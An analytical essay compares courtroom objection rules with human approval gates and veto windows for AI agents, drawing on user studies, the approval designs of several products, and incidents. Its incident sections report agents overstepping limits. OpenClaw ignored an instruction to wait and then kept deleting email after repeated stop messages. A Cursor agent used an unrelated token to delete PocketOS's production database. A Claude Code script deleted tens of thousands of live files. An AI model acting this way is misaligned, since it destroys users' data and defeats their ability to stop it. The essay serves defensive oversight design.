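To give a person the same chance to object, an agent has to state the exact action and its target, stop, and wait for the person's decision before continuing. For example, it should write "Delete the folder Contracts 2009–2015, which has no backup" rather than "I'm going to free up some space", so that the office manager knows what the company would lose.

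OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat, has an approval prompt of this kind for commands. According to its documentation, the prompt shows the command with all its details, the folder where it will run, the agent asking, and the location of the program it would start. A nontechnical user could see all of that and still not know whether a backup exists, so a request to delete something should also show whether there is one.

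The software around the agent can enforce the stop. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the system registers the request, notifies the person responsible and suspends the agent until that person responds.

An agent can still do other work while one of its actions awaits approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a notice that its request is pending, with an estimated waiting time, and can work on other tasks until the decision arrives. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions, likewise lets actions continue if they don't depend on the result of a deferred one. It also limits how many deferred actions can build up in a session, and the system refuses any beyond that limit.

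An agent can work on other tasks while it waits for approval, whereas a court doesn't question a second witness while the judge considers an objection to the first, so waiting should delay an agent's work less than it would delay a trial. But an agent that keeps working may also find another way to do what it asked permission to do. If the manager hasn't yet answered a request to delete the contracts folder, the agent might delete the files in it one at a time. The hold should therefore protect the folder's contents as well as block the original command.

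### Opening too early

An objection can also come too soon. The Court of Appeals of Texas cites *Bushell v. Dean*, a 1991 Texas Supreme Court decision, as a case in which a party lost an objection by making it prematurely. Such a rule probably exists because the judge has nothing definite to rule on before the question is asked. The van driver's lawyer may expect the shopkeeper to repeat what the customer said, but the cyclist's lawyer may ask only what the shopkeeper saw. The court that refused to let a continuing objection protect every private conversation between two spouses had a similar concern, since the ruling depended on the details of each conversation.

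The counterpart for an agent is approval of a plan before its details are settled. Suppose that on Monday an office manager approves a plan to "delete folders nobody needs." On Wednesday a colleague moves the only signed copies of some contracts into one of those folders, and on Thursday the agent deletes it. The manager's approval of the plan is in the log, but the manager never had a chance to object to deleting the contracts.

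According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the approval step in ChatGPT Actions, among others, applies to a tool in general rather than to the exact command. OpenClaw's prompt offers "always allow" alongside "allow once," and a user who picks "always allow" gives up the chance to object to later uses of the command. That may be sensible for a command that lists files, but not for one that deletes them.

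Careful approval is of little use if the software then carries out a different action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether agent toolkits tie an approval to the exact action that the person saw. Of the eight cases it could measure, three did, one partly did, and four did not. OpenAI's toolkit passed because it stops if the details of the action have changed since the request. In five cases, an approval could also take effect twice if the software went back to an earlier saved state, because the approval had no expiry of its own.

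These weaknesses have caused problems in released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) collected 17 published security notices about flaws, since fixed, in which an agent product did something lasting that its user or operator had not authorized. In 12 cases, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did more than the approval covered. In the other five, something such as a script or setting had changed, and the product still accepted the old approval. The notices can't show how common such flaws are, because the researchers chose them for having this kind of flaw. They do show that a designer who guards only against later changes will miss part of the problem.

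One remedy is to save the request and run exactly what was saved. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the tool's name, the details of the call and the assessment of its risk, and resumes from that copy. But the target of the request can still change before approval. A saved request to delete a folder will delete whatever is in the folder when the approval arrives.

OpenClaw deals with part of that problem by blocking a command if the file it would run has changed since the approval (*exec approvals*, 2026). It also won't create an approval if it can't identify exactly one local file to check. The documentation describes this as a best effort, because a program can load other code in ways the check doesn't follow.

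*Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, goes further by checking an action again under the current rules after a person approves it. The approval is one more fact in that check and does not authorize the action directly. If the manager approved a payment on Monday and the company froze the supplier's account on Tuesday, a rule about frozen accounts could still stop the payment.

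An approval should therefore cover one stated action, work once, and expire sooner if the facts can change quickly. An approval to delete an archive that nobody edits might reasonably last a day, but even an hour may be too long for a folder in constant use. Approving a whole plan in advance can save people time, but only if the plan is specific enough for them to see what they are allowing.

### Approval gates and veto windows

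The difference between an approval gate and a veto window is much older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying how people control undersea robots, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the human. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it chooses an action and tells the human in time to stop it. In a later version of the scale, which Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000, level 6 gives the human "a restricted time to veto."

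Level 5 is an approval gate, and level 6 is a veto window. At level 7, the computer acts first and tells the human afterward. A veto window has the same effect if nobody reads its notices in time.

Some current products offer no veto window. The workflow system for scientists in *PegasusAI Studio* has three settings. At "assist," the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve," the default, the agent does routine work but asks before riskier steps. At "autopilot," it acts without confirmation. Users who tire of approval requests can therefore only switch to autopilot, which gives them no chance to object beforehand, although a veto window would suit many of the steps that use few resources and can be undone.

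Someone also has to decide when a veto window closes, and judges disagree about that. In *Beall*, the lawyer heard the word "policy" but asked an unrelated question about where Ditmore filled his prescriptions before objecting, apparently to avoid drawing the jury's attention to the insurance. The majority held that an objection can be timely without being immediate, and that the trial judge should normally decide what is timely. Koehler would have required the objection at the earliest opportunity. Otherwise, he argued, neither the lawyer nor the judge could know whether an objection one, two or three questions later was still in time. Beall lost anyway, because the court did not think the remark had changed the $113,200 verdict.

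A computer can supply the certainty that Koehler wanted, since a ten-minute window closes after exactly ten minutes, but it doesn't supply the majority's flexibility. A judge can hear why a lawyer objected late and still do something about the answer, for instance by declaring a mistrial. If the manager's veto arrives one second after the agent has erased the contracts, they can't be recovered, whatever the reason for the delay. Any allowance for a slow reply has to be made beforehand, by setting a longer window or giving the manager a button to ask for more time.

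### When nobody answers

An approval gate also needs a deadline, or unanswered requests will accumulate. *Human in the loop*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, advises setting timeouts so that a workflow does not wait indefinitely. The designer must then decide what happens when the time runs out.

Several recent designs refuse the action or keep it waiting when no one responds. The AARM specification recommends refusal when an approval request times out. Deferred actions wait for an automated process or a person to resolve them. If neither does, the specification makes refusal the default and forbids the system from going ahead. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, the agent waits until the person responds.

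OpenClaw treats a timeout as a refusal, but has a separate setting for when no screen is available to show the request to anyone. OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, an unofficial guide, says the system can then block the command, allow it only if it is on an approved list, or allow everything. The guide calls blocking the safe default and urges extreme caution with allowing everything. That last option removes the approval gate when nobody can be asked. Similarly, a gate that lets an action through after a timeout is only a veto window, even if it is labeled an approval gate.

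Each default suits different actions and has its own cost.

| If nobody answers | Suitable for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drops the action | Irreversible actions that can wait for a new request, such as deleting old files | The agent may have to repeat work, and a deadline may pass |
| The action keeps waiting | Irreversible actions at the end of a long task, such as emailing a finished report to a customer | Requests pile up, and the facts behind them go out of date |
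| The agent goes ahead | Actions that are cheap to undo but expensive to delay, such as editing a file whose earlier versions are saved | Any mistake that nobody notices in time takes effect |

Refusal is sometimes the riskier choice. Suppose an agent sees someone using an employee's account to copy customer records at three in the morning and asks to suspend the account. If nobody is awake to answer and the agent waits, the records may be gone, whereas an administrator can restore access in the morning if the suspension was a mistake.

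A simple comparison covers both cases. Let p again be the chance that the action is harmful and L the loss if it is, and let W be the cost of leaving a harmless action undone. When nobody answers, going ahead is the better default if

p × L < (1 − p) × W.

For the contracts, suppose p is 0.001, L is $500,000 and W is $20, because the server can stay full for another day. Going ahead would lose $500 on average and save about $20, so the agent should refuse. For the employee's account, suppose there is a 30% chance that the activity is innocent, a mistaken suspension costs $100, and a real leak would cost $50,000. Going ahead would cost $30 on average, compared with $35,000 for waiting, so the agent should suspend the account and tell the administrator.

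Few designers will have numbers this good, but the gap between the two sides is often so large that rough guesses lead to the same choice. If they are close, the designer can send the request to a second person before time runs out.

### The chance of stopping a bad action

Giving people more time helps only if time was what they lacked. A veto works if the person looks at the request, recognizes the danger and responds before the window closes. The chance of stopping a bad action is therefore

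chance of looking × chance of recognizing the danger × chance of responding within the window,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. "Looking" here means reading the request properly, whenever the person gets to it.

Suppose the office manager reads 80% of requests properly, recognizes 60% of the dangerous ones among those, and responds within a ten-minute window half the time. The manager then stops 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of the dangerous actions. The 60% is an assumption, though it falls within the range Hossain and colleagues found for their volunteers.

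If the designer replaces the window with an approval gate, the last factor becomes 1, because the agent waits until the manager responds. The manager now stops 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the dangerous actions, twice as many as with the window. More than half still go through, because the gate does not prevent the manager from approving actions without reading them or without seeing what is wrong.

This assumes that the manager eventually answers every request. If one in ten requests never gets an answer, a gate that refuses on timeout blocks those as well, and the total blocked rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.48, or about 53%. The gate also blocks one in ten of the harmless actions.

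With a longer window, the manager can stop almost as many dangerous actions as with a gate. If allowing an hour instead of ten minutes raises the chance of a response in time from 50% to 90%, the manager stops about 43% of the dangerous actions. Extending the window further cannot raise that figure above 48%, but a clearer request can. If it raised the chance of recognizing the danger from 60% to 90%, the manager would stop 36% with the ten-minute window and 72% with a gate.

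The last factor matters most when an agent works fast. If it can finish a deletion in seconds, even an alert person who first hears about the deletion when it starts has almost no chance of responding in time.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The formula also works only if a response stops the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, found that her response did not stop her agent, OpenClaw. It had worked well for weeks sorting email in a small test inbox before she used it on her real one. According to a post by Yue that Willison (2026) reproduced, her instruction was "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

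OpenClaw began clearing out the inbox without asking. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction to wait. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the conversation and any data it is working on. In compaction, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter summary when the agent nears that limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture in a format that throws away detail.

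Yue noticed while it was happening. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and shut down its processes. In the formula's terms, she looked, recognized the danger and responded within about a minute.

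Accounts differ on how much she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. In Ahmed's (2026) column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, the researcher Kate Crawford describes the loss of the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot was meant to "trash" older messages, and people can often recover trashed messages for a while. The sources document the failure of the stop messages much better than the size of the loss.

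Yue called it a "rookie mistake." Her instruction to pause was only in the chat, so it depended on the model retaining and following it. Afterward, the agent apologized and said it had written a rule into its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. This was an improvement because, as Tom's Hardware notes, a rule in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. But the rule is still an instruction the model has to read and follow, and it doesn't block the agent from acting without approval.

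The stop messages failed for a related reason. According to Tom's Hardware, other users told Yue that OpenClaw had a hard-coded response to a plain "stop." Her messages were worded more naturally. Within days, a test release from OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" to the recognized phrases, allowed exclamation marks after them, and recognized an exact "do not do that" as a stop command. The release notes do not mention Yue, but two of the additions match what she had typed. The phrase must still stand alone in the message, so a frightened user who adds an explanation may fail to stop the agent. A large stop button that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox would be safer than any list of phrases.

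Witnesses also sometimes keep talking after an objection. A judge is in the room and can order them to stop, so the court doesn't rely on their remembering an earlier instruction. The equivalent for an agent is a gate in the software that carries out its commands. On a Mac, according to OpenClaw's *exec approvals*, a separate app enforces the approvals and runs the approved commands itself. The settings are in a file on the computer, not in the chat, so an agent that had forgotten every instruction would still have to wait for the app, provided that the gate covered the command and the agent could not change the file.

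Training a model to be careful is still useful, because no designer will think of every action that needs a gate. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic asks them to weigh how reversible a harm would be. It also tells them not to check in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" and not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. Compaction would not erase this guidance as it erased Yue's instruction, because the model learns it in training. But the model would still have to judge when to pause, and if it underestimated the danger, it would not ask anyone.

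## Whether the person asked will catch a bad action

A gate in the agent's software can ensure that a person sees a dangerous request before the agent acts on it, but the person still has to read the request properly and recognize the danger. The courtroom rule offers little help with this because it assumes a capable objector.

### The lawyer and the user

Courts leave objecting to lawyers because, as *Objections* explains, a lawyer presumably knows the facts and issues of the case better than the judge does. The van driver's lawyer has also studied the rules of evidence and knows the recognized grounds for excluding an answer. An opponent is asking the question, and the lawyer's client gains if a damaging answer is never heard. If the lawyer isn't sure an objection is sound, a neutral judge will decide.

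The office manager is in nearly the opposite position, because the agent works for the manager and each request is a step toward something the manager wants done. Refusing a request delays the task, the manager has no list of grounds for refusal, and no judge will settle a doubtful case. The nearest courtroom equivalent would be relying on the cyclist's lawyer to object to their own questions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to supervise the agent while pursuing a goal with it. They also recall an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Trial lawyers get better at objecting by trying cases, but a manager who leaves the filing to an agent gradually forgets what is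 in the folders.

### What a specific objection requires

According to *Objections*, a lawyer has to state the ground of an objection partly so that the judge knows what to rule on and the other lawyer can rephrase the question or call a different witness. If only one page of a ten-page document contains hearsay, the objector must say which page. One lawyer objected "on all the grounds ever known or heard of," which was too vague for anyone to act on.

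A plain "deny" button has the same weakness. If the manager refuses to let the agent delete a folder, the agent can't tell whether it picked the wrong folder or shouldn't be deleting anything, and it may go on to the next folder. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends separate ways to deny a single action and to rule out a whole approach. A box for a short reason would also help, but it should be optional, because tired people would approve more requests if refusing took more effort.

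The manager can't object on a specific ground unless the request reveals one. A request to delete a folder should show at least the following.

| Detail | Example | Objection it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The folder "Contracts 2009–2015" on the office server | "That's the wrong folder." |
| Scope | All 412 files, three of which somebody changed this week | "Delete only the drafts." |
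| Effect | Everyone in the office loses the files | "The lawyers still use those." |
| Way back | None, because there is no backup | "Make a copy first." |

Hossain and colleagues tested how much this kind of detail helps. They gave each of their four approval screens to 20 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, and those who saw its exact details approved 43.3%. A third screen added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approvals fell to 32.5%. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, and approvals fell to 24.2%.

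The improvement from the third screen to the fourth could be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for supplying the facts than for any particular way of arranging them. Volunteers also took about twice as long to decide with the fourth screen as with the first, and they refused more of the harmless requests. When the problem lay in a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fuller screens.

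*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also increased their false confidence.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automatic check would replace most approval requests in the company's coding agent. It included a controlled experiment comparing the check with people.

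A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

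Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
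| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have blocked 943 commands. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If the testers had caught the commands that the check allowed at the same rate as the others, they would have blocked about 17 of those 116 commands, not six. Commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too, though the numbers are small. Willison pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and these testers would have blocked few of those.

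### What fatigue costs

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automatic check performed equally well throughout the session. The most likely explanation is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many routine requests. Testers who approved everything without reading may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, in which case some of the drop would reflect which testers got that far.

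Such a drop would make the gate that protects $500,000 worth of data less valuable, but still worth having. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the earlier cost formula gives average savings of 0.001 × 0.17 × $500,000 = $85 per request for a reviewer who catches 17% of harmful actions, and $25 for one who catches 5%. Both are well above the assumed $1 cost of asking. But the drop would raise the smallest loss that justifies a gate from about $5,900 to $20,000.

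The missing $60 is a cost of the fifty earlier requests. It adds $1.20 to each, which is more than the $1 assumed for the reviewer's time and wrong refusals. A designer who adds routine requests because each takes only a few seconds may therefore overlook more than half of their cost.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The rate doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more suggestive of reflexive clicking on permission prompts. But they may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one, while few people have a preference about a routine command.

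*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that stops asking about an action because the user has approved it twenty times may therefore be relying on approvals the user gave carelessly.

### How far the result applies

With this many testers, chance alone would probably not move the 13.6% by more than about two percentage points. The setting raises more doubt. Anthropic sells the product whose check did so well, and published the result to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. People protecting their own work might be more careful, but they might also be more rushed.

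Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether somebody who missed one would learn from the mistake. Anthropic's account also omits how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Most importantly for irreversible actions, the experiment did not test careful reviewers who see only a few serious requests. If an agent asks a records manager about a permanent deletion twice a month and describes each one fully, that manager may do much better than a tester clicking through dozens of routine prompts. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on).

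### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People did much better in several other experiments. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reported on a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

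In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

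That figure partly reflects personal preference. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were away.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
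| Yan, people asked about every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

People caught far more when bad requests were common. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers, the tasks and the kinds of harm all differed, and the game's players knew they were looking for threats. But psychologists have found the same pattern in experiments that change only how often a target appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more when targets are rare.

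An agent that works well rarely asks its user to approve a harmful action. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a user who answers ten a day will see a harmful one about every three months. Experiments in which a third or half of the requests are harmful therefore probably overstate the share a user would catch at work.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied the related problem of whether programmers notice faults in an agent's finished code. Each of 36 participants completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed a visible test for another, and contained a hidden fault for the third. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second, though practice may also have helped.

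A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

In 34 of the 43 cases in which participants missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57.1%. This suggests choosing a reviewer who knows the files or accounts, rather than one who knows the agent, to approve deletions or payments.

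Two further experiments had mixed results. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), fewer than one in ten of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had turned their agent against them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages designed to manipulate them, for example into buying something they didn't want. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which is sensible if the next step can't be undone.

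### Asking less often

The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that people would catch more bad actions if agents asked them less often. Holding only irreversible actions for approval would also make harmful requests a larger share of what a person reviews. Suppose an agent makes a thousand tool calls, of which eight are irreversible and one of those eight is harmful. A person who reviews only the irreversible calls has to find one bad request among eight instead of one among a thousand.

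The direct evidence is weaker than this reasoning. For a second group in Yan's experiment, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 requests. But the study took only about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for people to tire of the requests.

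A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 requests each and blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went too far (39.6%). Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they usually said yes even when the action went too far. A designer who cuts the number of requests should therefore measure whether people refuse more of the bad actions.

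Supervision also takes time that managers may not have planned for. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, reports that most found supervising the agents demanding even when their overall workload fell. It recommends treating supervision as part of the job and leaving enough time for it.

### A second reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues propose that whoever approves an action should not benefit from it. This would make the veto more like a courtroom objection, which comes from the opposing side. At the office, an archivist who gains nothing from freeing server space could review deletions.

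Besides having no stake in the action, the person asked needs a reason to object. Anthropic's testers had no stake in the code they were working on, and 86% of them still approved the dangerous command. A lawyer has a reason to object, and so does an archivist whose job is to preserve records, but a colleague who happens to be free does not. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want organizations to reward careful review and to drop productivity targets that discourage it.

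How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether both reviewers miss the same things. Two reviewers who each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous actions would together catch about 25%, but the second would add nothing if they always missed the same ones. Research on visual search gives some reason to expect their misses to overlap. Chen and Howe cite a finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed, since a later experiment found a benefit from using two people.

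Reviewers with different knowledge are more likely to miss different things. The archivist may recognize the contracts, while an administrator may know that the server has no backup. Two colleagues with the same job who read the same short prompt are more likely to make the same mistake.

Some AI companies already use a person as the second reviewer behind an automatic monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of those reviewers. Their job is hard if the monitor blocks most bad actions first, because the remaining ones are rarer and, judging by the 6 out of 116 in Anthropic's experiment, harder to recognize.

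### Planting test requests

Threats are rare in airport baggage, so many airports project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. Screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they caught them. The software around an agent could likewise plant bad requests among the real ones a person is asked to approve, as long as approving a planted request has no effect.

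*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only one that worked gave people occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them how they had done, though they also raised more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread the planted targets out instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback helped the students find more of the real ones, and false alarms stayed rare. But when people looked for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared among the planted targets. Planted deletions would therefore probably not help a manager notice a leak of customer records.

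Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared planted targets with a second reader at the same total workload. In their more realistic experiment, planting led people to report more targets, both real and false, without making them better at telling the two apart. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Even that result could be worthwhile for irreversible actions by agents, because a wrong refusal usually costs little. Suppose planted requests raised the share of bad actions caught from 5% back to 17%, but also raised wrong refusals from 10% to 30%. With $500,000 at stake, the extra catches would save $60 per request. The extra wrong refusals would cost about $1 per request if each one causes $5 of extra work.

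Planted requests also measure how often the reviewer catches bad requests, a rate that is used in the cost formula and that designers would otherwise have to guess. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known bad outputs and replays of past near misses to the requests that people review, then counting how many they catch. If a manager refuses 40 of 100 planted requests, the catch rate for that kind of request is 40%, give or take ten points.

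The planted tests have to continue because their effect fades. Chen and Howe report that a burst of frequent targets helps for only a few dozen trials, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to lose their caution after a single correct task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break or retraining, but warn that employers could also use the records to evaluate staff. A reviewer who fears a bad score can avoid one by refusing everything, so the score should also count wrong refusals.

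## What changes when the agent acts at machine speed

Lawyers have very little time to object. Montz, in *Trial Objections from Beginning to End*, describes a lawyer who has half a second to object after the other side asks a surgeon about a patient's injured neck. In that time she must recognize a possible problem with the question, judge whether an objection would be sound, decide whether to risk it in front of the jury, and say it aloud, with an eighth of a second for each step. If she takes longer, the surgeon will probably have answered.

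Montz describes this pressure as a practitioner and did not time anyone. The lawyer also has more time than the description suggests, because she can start thinking before the question ends. Montz's example is almost fifty words long and would take about twenty seconds to say.

An agent may give no such warning, and it can do a great deal of damage before anyone reacts. Two incidents in 2026 became well known for their speed, but in the better-documented one, the lack of an effective veto point mattered at least as much.

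### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database behind it. The company's founder, Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test version of the system when it came across a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a token, a key that lets a program give commands to Railway, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

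Railway confirmed the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent the request through Railway's API, the interface programs use. The API carried out the deletion at once and offered no way to undo it. Only Crane gives the nine-second figure, without explaining what it covers.

Railway's API gave nobody time to veto the deletion. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Neither account states whether Cursor was supposed to ask a person before running the command. According to Crane, the agent had written instructions against destructive actions, and when he asked for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model composes such an explanation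 afterward and may have no reliable record of why it acted.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists mostly limit where a program may act, such as within one project, so a token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete that system's database.

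When Crane published his account, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the whole database, but too late for that Saturday's customers. The recovery came about two days after the deletion, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

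### The 48,218 files

The evidence for the second incident is weaker. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted tens of thousands of files from a working project. News reports such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* rely on this post, which has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

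The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analyzing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to work on copies and leave the live files alone, and ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last task was to rebuild a test copy of the project. Antipov explains that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

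By the developer's count, the script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second, as well as 7,332 files from the old copy. It also damaged the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions that programmers normally use to undo mistakes. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer admitted having no current remote copy. The agent warned the developer that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

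None of these reports gives the agent's permission settings or establishes whether the developer approved the script before it ran, or whether any of the files were recovered. Claude Code's built-in protection can confine commands to certain folders, but Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without an additional Linux system.

### Watching and interrupting

Speed defeats a person who watches an agent and tries to interrupt it. If an agent does damage at a steady rate, the loss is

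damage per second × seconds until the agent actually stops.

At 468 files a second, the script would have deleted 234 live files in the half-second that Montz allows a lawyer. A developer who needed thirty seconds to notice the problem, understand it and stop the script would have lost about 14,000 files. At PocketOS, one request deleted the whole volume, so there was nothing to interrupt.

The seconds in the formula continue until the agent stops, however promptly somebody objects, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

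The trading firm Knight Capital suffered a much larger loss of this kind in 2012, through ordinary software rather than an AI agent. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which contains the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying those findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012, a technician installing new code on its eight servers missed one. On August 1, orders that reached this server triggered an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. The router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more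 than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

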